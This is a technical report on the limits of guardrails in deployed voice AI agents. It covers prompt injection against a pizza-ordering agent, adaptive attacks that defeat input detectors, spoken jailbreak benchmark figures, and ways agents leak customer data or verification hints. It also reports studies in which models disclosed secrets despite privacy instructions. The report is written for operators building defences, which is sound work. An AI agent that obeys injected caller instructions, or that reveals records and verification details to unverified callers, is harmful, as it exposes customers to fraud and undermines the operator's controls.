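# Limits of guardrails in deployed voice AI agents: how a locked-down system can still leak through conversation

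## How a deployed voice agent works and what it can leak

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and can look up records or take actions for the caller. Companies use voice agents on telephone lines that used to lead to a keypad menu or a queue. Alpha Bank in Greece announced one for its customer service line in July 2026. Callers describe what they want in Greek or English, and the agent passes them to a suitable adviser, as Cyprus Mail reported in *Alpha Bank expands AI partnership with ElevenLabs for voice banking* (2026). Other voice agents can give callers account information. Members of Quorum, a credit union, can authenticate themselves to its agent and ask about balances and transactions, according to a company press release on Business Wire in March 2026. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026), which presents a framework for testing voice agents with simulated attackers,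 also describes agents that reset passwords for IT help desks and agents that track and reschedule deliveries for logistics companies.

The operator, the company that runs the agent, sets guardrails, which are rules, filters or software checks meant to keep the agent within its permitted behaviour. An agent with many guardrails can still leak, meaning that its answers or behaviour can tell a caller something they are not entitled to learn. A hint or a confirmation counts as a leak as much as a number read aloud.

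### One call to a bank

*Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (Dhagat, Dabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a university prototype. No bank runs it, but it shows the parts of a voice agent clearly. Suppose a customer calls it to hear her balance and deactivate a lost card.

A telephone service answers, plays a recording notice and connects the customer to the agent. The system searches the bank's database for the number she is calling from; a registered number passes the first check. Speech recognition turns her words into text. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the prototype, reads that text together with its instructions and identifies her request for a balance. Because the model doesn't store balances, it calls a tool, a software function available to the agent, to fetch the figure from the bank's records. The tool returns the figure as text, the model writes a sentence containing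 it, and a speech synthesiser reads the sentence to the customer.

Dhagat and colleagues also require a PIN for what they class as critical tasks, such as activating or deactivating a card. The customer speaks the PIN or keys it in, and a separate tool compares it with the one on file for that phone number and account. The agent can use the card function only if the two match. The number lookup and the PIN together make up caller verification, the check that a caller is who they claim to be. If the customer asks for a person at any point, the system transfers the call. Afterwards, a language model writes a summary of the conversation for the bank's files.

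To verify a caller this way, some part of the system must already hold the correct answer. In the prototype, a tool compares the PINs, so the language model needs only the result. Li and colleagues also model agents that read the customer's record directly and compare the details themselves. Such an agent has the correct answers in its context while it talks to a caller who has not yet been verified.

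### Two common designs and a newer one

The prototype uses the older of the two common designs, which chains speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends the chain to operators who want to inspect or change the text between stages. They can store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model responds, and generate speech only after the workflow has reached an approved answer.

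In the other design a single model takes in audio and produces audio. It keeps track of the conversation and calls tools within the same session, which OpenAI recommends where callers need to interrupt and get quick replies. The operator gives up the text stage between hearing and answering, where a check could most easily stop a request. OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide*, written for its Python toolkit, lists only one kind of automatic content check for these agents, a check on the reply, which works from a transcript that accumulates while the agent is speaking. (Streaming audio and recognition errors bring difficulties of their own.)

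In a third, more recent arrangement, the voice model hands reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) introduces a model of this kind that listens and speaks at the same time. An operator who runs the backend can redact or discard results before the voice model receives them, but the separation helps little if the operator forwards the whole customer record. OpenAI also advises developers to keep secrets in their own application, because facts sent to the voice model for silent background use can still influence what it says later.

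### What the model has in front of it

Whatever the design, the model draws on a few sources of material during a call. One is the system prompt, the operator's written instructions, which the model reads before the conversation starts. *Build a voice agent that won't go off script* (Campbell, 2026), a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, shows a system prompt for a hotel receptionist. The prompt gives the agent's identity in one line, then lists what the agent may help with, what it must decline and how it should speak. It also covers callers who ask how the agent works.

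The conversation history grows to include the caller's words, the agent's replies, and often the agent's tool calls. Campbell advises developers to remove those calls before one agent passes a conversation to another, because the second agent may imitate calls to tools it does not have. Removing them also leaves the second agent with fewer internal names to reveal, a benefit Campbell does not mention.

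The model gets the rest of its information through tools. It needs each tool's name, a description of its purpose and the inputs it expects, and it reads the result after each call. Customer records usually reach the model this way, as do passages that a search tool retrieves from company documents. The operator decides how much data the agent can access. Some agents can read raw records, while others have only query-limited access, which means they can run preset queries on a database but cannot read the records themselves.

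All of this goes into one context, along with whatever the caller says. Campbell warns that a language model "cannot reliably separate its trusted instructions from adversarial input". This weakness also affects confidentiality, because a model can repeat, paraphrase or confirm anything it has read, and an instruction to withhold an item is just more text in the same context. Information that never enters the context is much safer, though a model may still guess it.

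### Where a guardrail can sit

Operators can place checks at several points during a call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* separates checks on the user's input, on the final output and around individual tool calls, and adds human approval for sensitive actions. A June 2026 tutorial from Red Hat, a software company, places such checks around a demonstration voice agent for ordering pizza. Campbell adds rules written into the tools and a second model that monitors the conversation from outside.

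| Position | What the guardrail works on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's own behaviour, by instruction only | Decline questions about the agent's configuration |
| Before the main model | The caller's latest words | Red Hat's filter for attempts to override instructions |
| Around or inside a tool | The requested function, its inputs and its result | Campbell's identity check before any booking lookup |
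| Before a sensitive action | The proposed action | A member of staff approves a cancellation |
| Before or during speech | The agent's reply | Red Hat's detector for phone, card and Social Security numbers |
| Outside the agent | The conversation as it unfolds | Campbell's observer, which sends the agent corrections |

These positions differ in what they can guarantee. Instructions in the system prompt work only if the model follows them, and Campbell tells developers to assume that a determined attacker will get past them. A rule in ordinary code does not depend on the model following it. In the hotel example, code stops verification after three failed attempts and sends the caller to a human, no matter how persuasive the caller has been. But code covers only the cases its programmer foresaw, and a rule that guards a tool does not restrict what the agent can say without using one.

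Checks can also miss parts of a call. OpenAI explains that in its toolkit, an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain, an output check only for the agent that produces the final answer, and a tool check only on the functions developers attach it to. A company that splits its service among several specialist agents may therefore leave parts of a call unchecked. Campbell's observer has a different gap because it corrects the agent's next turn without blocking the current one, which the caller still hears.

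### Four kinds of leak

**Operator instructions** are the contents of the system prompt. Leaking them harms the operator first, and the severity depends on what they contain. An instruction to be friendly is useless to an outsider, but a caller who learns the refund limit, or when the agent waives a check, can invent a story to fit, which puts customers at some risk too.

**Customer data** is what most people have in mind when they think of a leak. Li and colleagues give the example of a bank agent that reveals recent transactions, balances or credit scores beyond what the query called for. The customer loses privacy and may be defrauded with the leaked data, while the bank has to answer to its regulator. In logistics, the victim may be another business, since shipment details can expose its suppliers, trade routes and delivery schedules.

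**Hints about verification** are easier to overlook. The agent reveals no account information, but the caller can learn from its answer that a customer exists, that one of two details was wrong, or that a guessed address was close. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, reports that an agent can refuse a request and still give away details that make the identity check easier to beat. The harm to the customer may come later, when the caller uses the confirmed detail on a human clerk or at another company. A detector that searches replies for card numbers would miss a reply such as "that isn't the postcode we have".

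Such hints can come from code written to help callers. When a lookup fails in Campbell's hotel example, the tool returns a message to the model that it found no booking by that method, with a request to ask the caller again. This helps an honest guest who has misread a code, but if the agent repeats the first half of the message to a stranger, it reveals something about the hotel's records.

**Internal details** include tool names, error messages, retrieved documents and facts about the company's own systems. In the IT help desk setting, Li and colleagues mention internal IP addresses, device inventories and staff contact details. They class these as privacy leakage, along with customer data, but leaks of internal details mainly harm the operator and its employees. A tool name does little damage on its own, but a caller can use it to infer what the agent can do without having to ask.

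A single answer can leak more than one kind of information. For example, a retrieved document may contain a customer's name, and a system prompt may list the verification questions.

### Who is on the line

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do. The attacker here is an outsider who can only call and talk. They cannot read the system prompt, call logs or database, or plant text in documents the agent will later retrieve. They have no inside help and no technical means of faking a phone number or a customer's voice. Like any caller, they hear only the agent's words, the questions it asks and whether it transfers the call.

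A caller may already know some facts about a customer. They can get a name, a birth date or an old address from social media or an earlier data breach, and a former partner may know all three. Even a hint from the agent is then valuable, because a caller with two possible addresses only needs to learn which one is correct.

The caller may also ring again, so a limit of three attempts per call works only if the operator keeps the count after the caller hangs up. Li and colleagues build part of this behaviour into their simulated attacker, a language model given a goal and one of five personas, including a routine customer and a disgruntled employee. It chooses each utterance based on the whole conversation so far, up to a fixed number of turns. Its attempts are independent of each other, though, so it does not simulate a person who uses what they learned in one call during the next.

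### Leaks, unauthorized actions and harmful content

A leak gives the caller information they have no right to. An unauthorized action has an effect beyond the conversation, as when an agent approves a credit-limit increase for someone not entitled to it or reverses a charge that never existed. Harmful content, such as abuse or dangerous instructions, is objectionable whoever hears it, but a customer's balance is a leak only when someone other than the customer hears it. A filter that checks only the wording of a reply therefore cannot distinguish a leak from a proper answer. It must also check whether the caller has passed verification.

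The distinction between leaking information and taking an unauthorized action matters when an operator decides what to protect. Requiring human approval before a transfer guards against an unauthorized transfer, but the agent may already have confirmed the account holder's name before the approval step. A leak can also lead to an unauthorized action, since a caller may use a leaked verification detail to request something that the system then treats as legitimate.

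Prompt injection is input crafted so that a language model follows it instead of the operator's instructions. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model abandon its safety restrictions. Campbell treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, while others keep the two separate. A voice agent can leak information without either. For example, if a caller gives a wrong postcode and the agent says that everything else matched, the caller learns which detail to change without overriding any instruction.

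## What instructions and content filters block

Red Hat's pizza-ordering agent at first had no check on what callers said. A caller who told it to ignore its instructions could order a pizza for one dollar, and the agent confirmed the new total. Changing a price is an unauthorized action rather than a leak, but many leaks also start when a caller's words lead a model to depart from its rules. Red Hat then added a rule to the system prompt, a check on the caller's words and a check on the agent's replies, each of which stops some problems and misses others.

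### Rules in the system prompt

Red Hat's first fix was a short security paragraph in the system prompt. It instructs the model never to change prices, give away items or take on another role at a caller's request, and to ignore messages that try to cancel its rules. Red Hat says this makes the agent far harder to persuade, but gives no before-and-after count of attempts.

A prompt rule can apply to everything in the model's context, which is more than most filters check. No separate component enforces it, though, because the rule is just text in the same context as the caller's words. Developers mark the operator's text and train models to favour it, but this only makes a model more likely to follow the rule. They also train models to be helpful. When a caller describes a plausible need for something the rule forbids, the rule conflicts with the training to help, and a change of wording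 can change the reply.

Campbell expects prompt rules mainly to reduce accidental derailment and casual probing, as when a caller drifts into politics or asks out of curiosity how the agent was set up. This is useful because most callers are not attackers. He also advises developers to give the agent somewhere to send requests outside its scope, such as a front desk, because otherwise the model will improvise. Prompt rules typically miss requests that look like part of the agent's job.

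Models often break an instruction to keep something private, even without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites leakage of roughly 40% in meeting summaries despite explicit privacy instructions. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023), which tested text models on 20 generated meeting transcripts. In each transcript, three people discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that this person must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth person then joins, and nobody brings up either subject again. The researchers instructed each model to write a summary for all attendees and protect privacy, then searched the summary for the secret.

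GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. The rates for all six models ranged from 9% to 57%. In ten runs of the test, GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80% of the transcripts. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, and GPT-4's rate was then 40%.

Another test in the same study hints at the cause. GPT-4 tended not to reveal that someone had harmed themselves unless the disclosure would help another person. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this behaviour to training for helpfulness. They also read the reasoning that ChatGPT produced before it leaked a secret, and in most cases the model had acknowledged that privacy mattered. For an operator, a model's ability to recite a privacy rule is therefore poor evidence that it will apply the rule.

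The 40% figure comes from old models and meeting summaries rather than telephone calls, so it is not an estimate for a current voice agent. But the problem persists. Reid and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which agents instructed to withhold private information still disclosed it while doing something useful, such as passing on a third person's availability. A delivery agent could make the same mistake by explaining that it can't offer Thursday because the customer is away until Friday.

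Campbell advises enforcing in code any rule that must hold. His company sells software for building voice agents, but the reasoning does not depend on its product. In the hotel example, he suggests limiting the room rate the agent can quote to a range taken from the hotel's database, so that callers cannot talk it into inventing a price. Similarly, if the pizza shop's ordering software takes the price from the menu, the model may still say "one dollar", but the customer pays the full amount.

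Code protects a price more easily than a secret, because the shop can correct a wrong price before payment, but the agent cannot take back an address once a stranger has heard it. Code can withhold the address from the model until the caller passes verification, which restricts what the model can access rather than what it says.

### Whether the system prompt is a secret

Many operators add a rule against revealing the system prompt. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks the main risks in applications built on language models, advises against relying on such a rule. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list, argues that the prompt is neither a secret nor a security control.

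Callers can work out many of an agent's rules by trying requests and observing the answers, even if they never hear the exact wording. If the agent grants a $40 refund and refuses a $60 one, the caller can infer that the limit is probably between those amounts.

OWASP's other reason is that the real fault usually lies elsewhere. Suppose an operator puts a database password in the system prompt so that the agent can look up bookings. The model doesn't need the password, because the lookup tool can store it and log in by itself. If the agent reads the prompt aloud, the caller may be able to use the password to reach the database directly, where none of the agent's guardrails apply. The operator could have prevented this by keeping the password out of the model's context, even if the agent still reveals its instructions.

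The same entry gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP warns that someone who learns the limit could get around it, but this is true only if the model alone enforces it. If the bank's payment software rejects anything above $5,000, knowing the limit gains the caller little. OWASP is not entirely consistent here, since it also describes such internal rules as information that operators should keep confidential. The sensible reading is that operators should write the prompt as though callers will eventually learn its contents, and move anything that would do harm if revealed elsewhere. Some guidance is hard to move because it calls for judgement, such as when to waive a fee as a gesture of goodwill. The operator must then either accept that callers may learn it or leave the decision to staff.

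OWASP published a new edition on August 4, 2026, ranking prompt injection first for the third time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The entry on system prompts is now a broader category, "Hidden Context Exposure", according to the security company Akamai. SecureFlag, which trains developers in security, says the category covers all hidden context and advises developers to assume that users can discover it. A bank can tolerate callers learning its agent's instructions, but it can't let strangers hear its customers' balances, so it has to control when those balances enter the context.

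### Checks on what the caller says

An input check examines the caller's words before the main model acts on them. Typically, a smaller model called a classifier scores how closely the text resembles known attacks, and software blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. The classifier does not converse or use tools, and it runs separately from the agent, so, as Campbell points out, an injection that succeeds against the agent does not also disable the check.

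Red Hat put its input check in front of the supervisor, the model that passes each request to a specialist agent. If a detector flags the request, the conversation stops there and the caller hears a fixed message about unsuitable content, with a request to rephrase.

The first detector Red Hat tried gave no warning for either of two versions of the one-dollar request, the attack that had prompted the work. A plain attempt to cancel the agent's instructions scored 0.568, which Red Hat considered ambiguous, while a customer's question about ordering a pepperoni pizza scored 0.77. Any threshold low enough to catch the plain attempt would also have blocked the pizza question.

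Red Hat then tried a newer and larger detector from Protect AI. It blocked all four manipulation attempts in the test, with scores above 0.9999, and let both ordinary orders through. The change closed the gap Red Hat knew about. But the test consisted of six text messages chosen by the developer, so it provides little evidence of how the detector would handle attacks the developer did not think of.

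The input check also covers only the caller's latest message. This restriction is meant to avoid false alarms. When Red Hat first switched on every available detector, the security paragraph in the system prompt set off the one for prompt injection, presumably because the paragraph describes the attacks it forbids. But a single message can be unclear on its own. One of Red Hat's test messages, "Large, please", makes sense only with the agent's previous question. A check on the latest message therefore cannot detect a purpose that becomes clear only over several turns.

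A wider view would not solve the other main problem, which is that an improper request can be worded exactly like a proper one. A stranger who asks for the address on an order uses the same words as the customer who placed it. The question contains no manipulation for a detector to find, and the detector has no information about who is asking.

### Checks on what the agent is about to say

An output check examines the agent's reply, ideally before the caller hears it, though with live audio the agent may already be speaking. It doesn't need to recognise the caller's method, so it can stop a leak that began with an innocent question. OWASP prefers an independent check on the output to instructions in the system prompt. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a security test in which a text-based support assistant refused every direct question about itself and didn't reveal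 its system prompt, but still gave out internal data. Operators therefore need to check the answers as well as the questions.

In the pizza shop, the output check looks for abusive language and for personal data with a fixed pattern, such as card numbers. If a card number appears in the expected format, the check catches it no matter what story the caller told. But it misses hints about verification, which have no fixed format.

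A content filter can also miss information in an unexpected format. Campbell's example prompt for the hotel includes a rule to spell out numbers, because speech synthesis reads words more reliably than digits. A pattern written for digits will not match a card number written as "four, one, seven". An operator who uses both the rule and the filter has to check the reply before the digits become words, or write patterns for both forms.

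Reid and colleagues describe content filters on outgoing messages as a last line of defence that works best on structured fields, because ordinary language is too ambiguous for a filter to judge reliably. A second language model can catch some of what these filters miss. ElevenLabs' *Our layered safety framework for AI agents* describes custom guardrails that an operator writes in plain language and a small model evaluates. A bank could use one to stop its agent from telling callers which verification detail was wrong, but the small model will sometimes misjudge what the agent says.

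A model that checks replies also needs the caller's verification status. Without it, the operator can only block account balances for all callers or for none.

| Layer | What it examines | How it decides | What it catches well | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt rule | The model's whole context | The model weighs the rule with everything else | Drift and casual probing | A disclosure that seems helpful |
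| Input check | The caller's words, in Red Hat's case only the latest message | A score for resemblance to attacks | Familiar attempts to override instructions | A proper-sounding request from the wrong person |
| Output check | The agent's reply | A pattern match or a second model's judgement | Data in a fixed format | A hint, a confirmation or an unusual format |

### Several layers against a persistent attacker

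Because each layer misses different things, vendors recommend combining them. ElevenLabs, Alpha Bank's partner in voice banking, sells guardrails for each stage. Its input check can end a conversation that shows signs of prompt injection. While the agent decides what to do, another guardrail repeats the operator's instructions to keep the model from drifting in a long call. A workflow can also require verification before the agent shares account details. Validators then check the reply. ElevenLabs concedes that "no non-deterministic system can protect against every risk", referring to systems whose answers vary from one run to the next. The company gives no figures for how many attacks the combination stops.

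Layered filters can be weaker than their individual miss rates suggest. If each of two filters misses one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But filters built in similar ways tend to miss similar attacks. An adaptive attacker, who chooses each attempt based on earlier responses, can also keep trying until one passes both.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences for text models under that kind of pressure. The defences included prompt rules, extra training, filters and systems that watch for changes in a hidden test signal. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates close to zero under their own scoring rules, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks not designed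 for the defence in question.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against attacks that adapted to the system's responses. Automated systems proposed an attack, scored the response and used the score to improve the next attempt. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences by hand. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

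The study tested some form of both layers that Red Hat added in front of its model. Two of the defences used prompting to emphasise the legitimate task. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The study also tested four filters, including the Protect AI detector that had done so well in the pizza shop. The adaptive search beat that detector in more than 90% of cases, and the most resistant filter failed in 71%. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

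A caller is in a weaker position than these attackers. The automated search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, while a caller to the pizza shop hears only a fixed message. Nasr and colleagues also didn't tightly limit computing power, and many of their tests hid the attack in material the model was processing for someone else. None of the tests involved a telephone, so the 90% figure can't be used to predict results for calls to a bank.

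In tests by Nasr and colleagues, human participants with limited information and feedback succeeded in every scenario. On one subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A claim that a guardrail blocks 99% of attacks therefore deserves little weight unless the testers were free to adapt their attacks. The researchers still recommend detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attempts.

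### The cost of blocking honest callers

A stricter filter can catch more attacks, but it also causes more false refusals, in which a guardrail blocks a legitimate request. Nasr and colleagues explain that many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary text.

False refusals add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bank's agent takes 10,000 calls a day, and 20 of the callers want someone else's data. Every caller speaks ten times, and the input filter checks each utterance. On its strict setting, the filter stops 18 of the 20 attackers and wrongly flags one honest utterance in 1,000. A single false alarm interrupts the call, so if the alarms are independent, the filter interrupts about 1% of honest calls (1 − 0.999¹⁰). On its lenient setting, it stops 12 attackers and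 wrongly flags one honest utterance in 10,000.

| Setting | Attackers stopped | Attackers missed | Honest callers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18 | 2 | about 100 |
| Lenient | 12 | 8 | about 10 |

Under the strict setting, roughly 85% of the callers the filter interrupts are honest customers. Compared with the lenient setting, the filter stops six more attackers and interrupts 90 more honest customers, or 15 for each additional attacker.

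Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what follows each interruption. ElevenLabs lets operators choose between ending the call, transferring it to a person and having the agent try its reply again. If each transfer takes five minutes of a clerk's time, the 90 extra interruptions would add seven and a half hours of work a day, which the bank might readily accept to stop six attempts at fraud. Hanging up on 90 customers would be much harder to justify.

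Genuine false alarms are also more likely in some conversations than others. When a customer changes her mind and asks the agent to forget everything she has just ordered, a detector may treat the request as an attempt to override the agent's instructions. Red Hat's input check blocks any caller who reads out a Social Security number, which is reasonable for a pizza shop, but at a bank that asks for the number to verify callers, the same setting would block customers for answering the agent's question. One detector classed the pizza menu as mild gibberish because a list of food names resembled random text, so Red Hat stopped using it to screen the specialist agents' replies.

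The study of meeting summaries found a similar trade-off in the models themselves. InstructGPT, an older model, had the lowest leak rate at 9%, but it left out the information everyone needed in 64% of its summaries. GPT-4 leaked the secret far more often but left that information out in only 10%. GPT-4 made at least one of these mistakes in 42% of its summaries, compared with 68% for InstructGPT. A low leak rate may only mean that a model says too little to be useful, so an operator comparing guardrails also needs to know how many honest callers went without an answer.

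An operator can be stricter at some points in a call than at others. Opening hours are public, so interrupting a customer who asks about them protects nothing. When a caller asks to change the phone number on an account, a few more false alarms may be worth accepting, as long as the caller is then transferred to a person who can complete the request.

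## How speech changes the guardrails

A text chatbot can hold back its finished reply until a check has run. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to checks on model output, makes this the default and recommends it where compliance is critical. On the telephone, the customer hears that wait as silence, so voice agents usually start speaking before the whole reply is ready. A check that works well in a chat window may then finish only after the caller has heard the leaked information.

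### Why a check can come too late

The model generates its reply in pieces, and the system plays the first piece while the model generates the rest. Operators want the first piece to come quickly. In October 2026, ElevenLabs' Eleven Realtime v1 Max took 470 milliseconds to respond, xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 took 810, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took 1,140 at its high reasoning setting, according to Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis*. A check that delays every reply by 200 to 500 milliseconds could double the wait for the fastest of these models.

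The following timeline is an illustration, and its times are invented. A caller who has not passed verification asks whether the address on an account is in Mill Lane. The model starts to reply, "Yes, Mill Lane is the address we have." In streaming mode, the caller hears the reply while the guardrail is still checking it. In blocking mode, the system waits for the check to finish before playing any audio.

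| Time after the caller stops speaking | Streaming | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | The caller starts to hear the reply | The system holds the first words |
| 600 ms | The model completes the sentence and the check starts | The model completes the sentence and the check starts |
| 800 ms | The caller has heard "Yes" | The caller has heard nothing |
| 900 ms | The check flags the reply and the system cuts the audio | The check flags the reply and the system discards it |

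In streaming mode, the caller still gets the answer even though the check correctly flags it. Blocking prevents the leak but makes every honest caller wait 900 milliseconds for each reply instead of 500.

Word order also affects whether a check can stop a leak in time. If the agent had begun with "Thanks for waiting, I've found the account", that would have taken nearly three seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, and the check would have finished long before the agent reached the address. Streaming checks therefore protect a card number, which takes several seconds to read out, much better than a confirmation given in the first word.

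### What the platforms do

ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*, the documentation for the company's voice-agent platform, describes a streaming mode and a blocking mode. Streaming is the default for custom guardrails, and ElevenLabs recommends it for voice and blocking for text. In streaming mode, a caller may hear a small portion of the reply, often under 500 milliseconds, before a block ends the call, which is long enough to hear a "yes". Blocking typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds of latency. By this account, neither mode fulfills the documentation's promise to stop bad replies before they reach the user "without adding latency".

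The choice of mode also determines what happens after a check flags a reply. In streaming mode, the recommended setting for voice, the platform can only end the call, so every false alarm disconnects the caller. With blocking mode, the model can instead retry up to three times, with new instructions that may include transferring the caller to a person. However, ElevenLabs warns that blocking can behave less predictably on voice, especially with retries. The feature is still in alpha, so these details may change.

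OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a check in the JavaScript version of the company's toolkit. The check reads the transcript of the agent's speech every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete, and it can cut off the reply if it finds a violation. OpenAI says this often happens before the user hears the unsafe part, because the model generates the transcript faster than the system speaks it. But 100 characters is roughly seven seconds of speech, so a reply shorter than that gets only the final check. Developers can also run the check only at the end, which gives a long reply more time to leak.

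When a reply is cut off, the operator may not know exactly what the caller heard. On a telephone line, playback lags behind generation, so OpenAI recommends tracking how much audio the caller has heard. Interrupted replies also have no final transcript. An operator investigating a possible leak may therefore need the call recording.

Retell AI, another voice-agent platform, replaces a prohibited reply with a safe message before the agent speaks it, and the call continues. This adds only about 50 milliseconds of delay. Its output check covers nine fixed topics, such as harassment, gambling and professional advice, but not customer data. A bank could use it to stop its agent from giving investment advice, but not from reading out another customer's address.

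Operators can also check a reply in parts. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, written for streamed text, describes a mode that holds back one or more chunks of a reply until they pass the check. A voice agent using this mode could say its first sentence while the system checks the next. The caller would wait less than if the system checked the whole reply first, but a check on one chunk could miss a leak that is recognizable only when combined with the next chunk.

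A bank could also answer general questions with a fast streaming agent that has no customer records in its context, and pass account enquiries to one that holds each reply until it has been checked. Only calls that involve customer records would then have the longer pauses. OpenAI advises developers to have an agent say that it is about to use a tool, which fills the silence while the tool runs. A similar phrase could fill the pause during a check.

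### When the filter and the model get different versions

Checks on the caller's words can come too late as well. When a single model processes the audio directly, a separate speech recogniser writes the transcript. OpenAI says this transcript can arrive after the model has started its reply. Developers can turn off automatic replies so that their software can inspect the caller's words first, but the caller then has to wait for the recogniser and the filter before the model begins.

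The filter and the model may also work from different versions of the request, a problem that waiting does not solve. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a gateway that sits between an operator's application and OpenAI's voice models. The gateway forwards the caller's audio unchanged, while its guardrail reads a transcript. OpenAI's developer documentation warns that this transcript may differ from the model's interpretation and calls it "a rough guide".

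If a caller on a bad line asks for "my husband's balance" and the recogniser writes "my balance", the filter checks an ordinary question in the transcript, while the model receives a request for someone else's data in the audio. Recognition errors can also make the filter block a caller for words they never said.

A transcript also leaves out tone, background noise and often a second voice in the room. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* (2026) warns that a transcript can look complete and still miss what happened in a conversation. Microsoft addresses this with four evaluators that assess the audio of complete conversations. They can help an operator find failures, but only after the caller has heard them.

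Finding out what a speech model heard can take some work. In *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* the voice-agent company Parloa compared speech systems. GPT-Realtime did not provide an equivalent transcript of its own in that set-up, so Parloa had the model repeat the words back.

The older chained design avoids this mismatch because the model and the filter receive the same text. That text may still be wrong, but the model cannot act on words that the filter never received. This is another reason for a bank to choose the chained design, which also lets the bank approve each reply before the agent speaks it.

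### Whether models refuse as reliably in speech

Developers usually build a speech model by adding audio to a language model that has already learned from text what to refuse. That training only partly carries over to speech. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested 12 audio models using a collection of 245,355 audio samples. One comparison used 246 undisguised harmful requests, as text and as synthetic speech, and another model scored the replies for harm. On average, the requests succeeded 21.5% of the time in audio and 17.0% in text.

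The average covers large differences between models. For LLaMA-Omni, the rate rose from 9.6% in text to 58.9% in audio, while for Qwen2-Audio it barely changed, from 6.9% to 7.3%. Two models did worse in text than in audio. The commercial model GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to only 3.3% of the spoken requests. These are older models, and their figures can't be used to predict how a current agent will behave. But they show that typed tests alone aren't enough to establish how an agent handles speech.

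*JALMBench* measures harmful content, not leakage. When Peng and colleagues added Llama Guard, a text filter, to check the replies, the success rate for the plain spoken requests fell from 21.5% to 0.4%. An operator should not expect a similar drop in leaks, because a filter can recognise dangerous instructions from their wording but cannot tell from the wording of an address that it has been leaked.

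### Misheard names and digits

Recognition errors also lock out honest customers during caller verification. In an ordinary sentence, the surrounding words help a recogniser work out a word it didn't catch. The surrounding digits in a PIN don't help, because any digit can follow any other. Codes with letters are also difficult because letters such as B, D and P sound alike on a telephone. Parloa therefore tested ordinary speech, digits and mixed letter-and-number codes separately on telephone-like audio. A low error rate for ordinary speech is a poor guide to how well an agent can take down an account number.

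Suppliers do not always publish the figures operators need. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its GPT-Live-1.1 voice model recognises letters and numbers more reliably, but it gave no test results, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*.

Small recognition errors add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a speech recogniser gets each digit right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It then gets a four-digit PIN right 92.2% of the time (0.98⁴), so if 10,000 customers a day say their PIN correctly, about 780 of them fail the first attempt. Asking again helps, but less than it would if the errors were independent, because a customer's accent and a noisy line stay the same.

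This gives designers a reason to accept near matches, which makes a PIN easier to guess. If the system allows one wrong digit in a four-digit PIN, it accepts the correct PIN and nine alternatives for each position, or 37 PINs in total.

| Rule | Honest customers who fail the first attempt | Chance that one random guess passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7.8% | 1 in 10,000 |
| One wrong digit allowed | 0.2% | 37 in 10,000, or about 1 in 270 |

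Accepting near matches is even riskier for personal details, because an impostor's guess is seldom random. A former partner who remembers the house number as 12 when it is 14 would pass. Some tolerance is reasonable for names that sound identical, such as Catherine and Katherine. Pronunciation doesn't reveal the spelling, so requiring an exact match would mostly reject callers because of the speech recogniser's mistakes.

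An agent that offers a helpful correction, such as asking whether the caller meant number 14, gives away the detail it is supposed to check. It is safer for the agent to read back what it heard before comparing it with the record, so the caller can correct a misheard digit without learning anything new. The agent has to do this every time, because reading the number back only after a mismatch would reveal that something was wrong. Diario TI also reports advice from the analysis site i-SCOOP that developers should validate, repeat and confirm names and digits in their own code. Entering a PIN on the keypad avoids speech recognition altogether, and the university banking prototype already offers that option.

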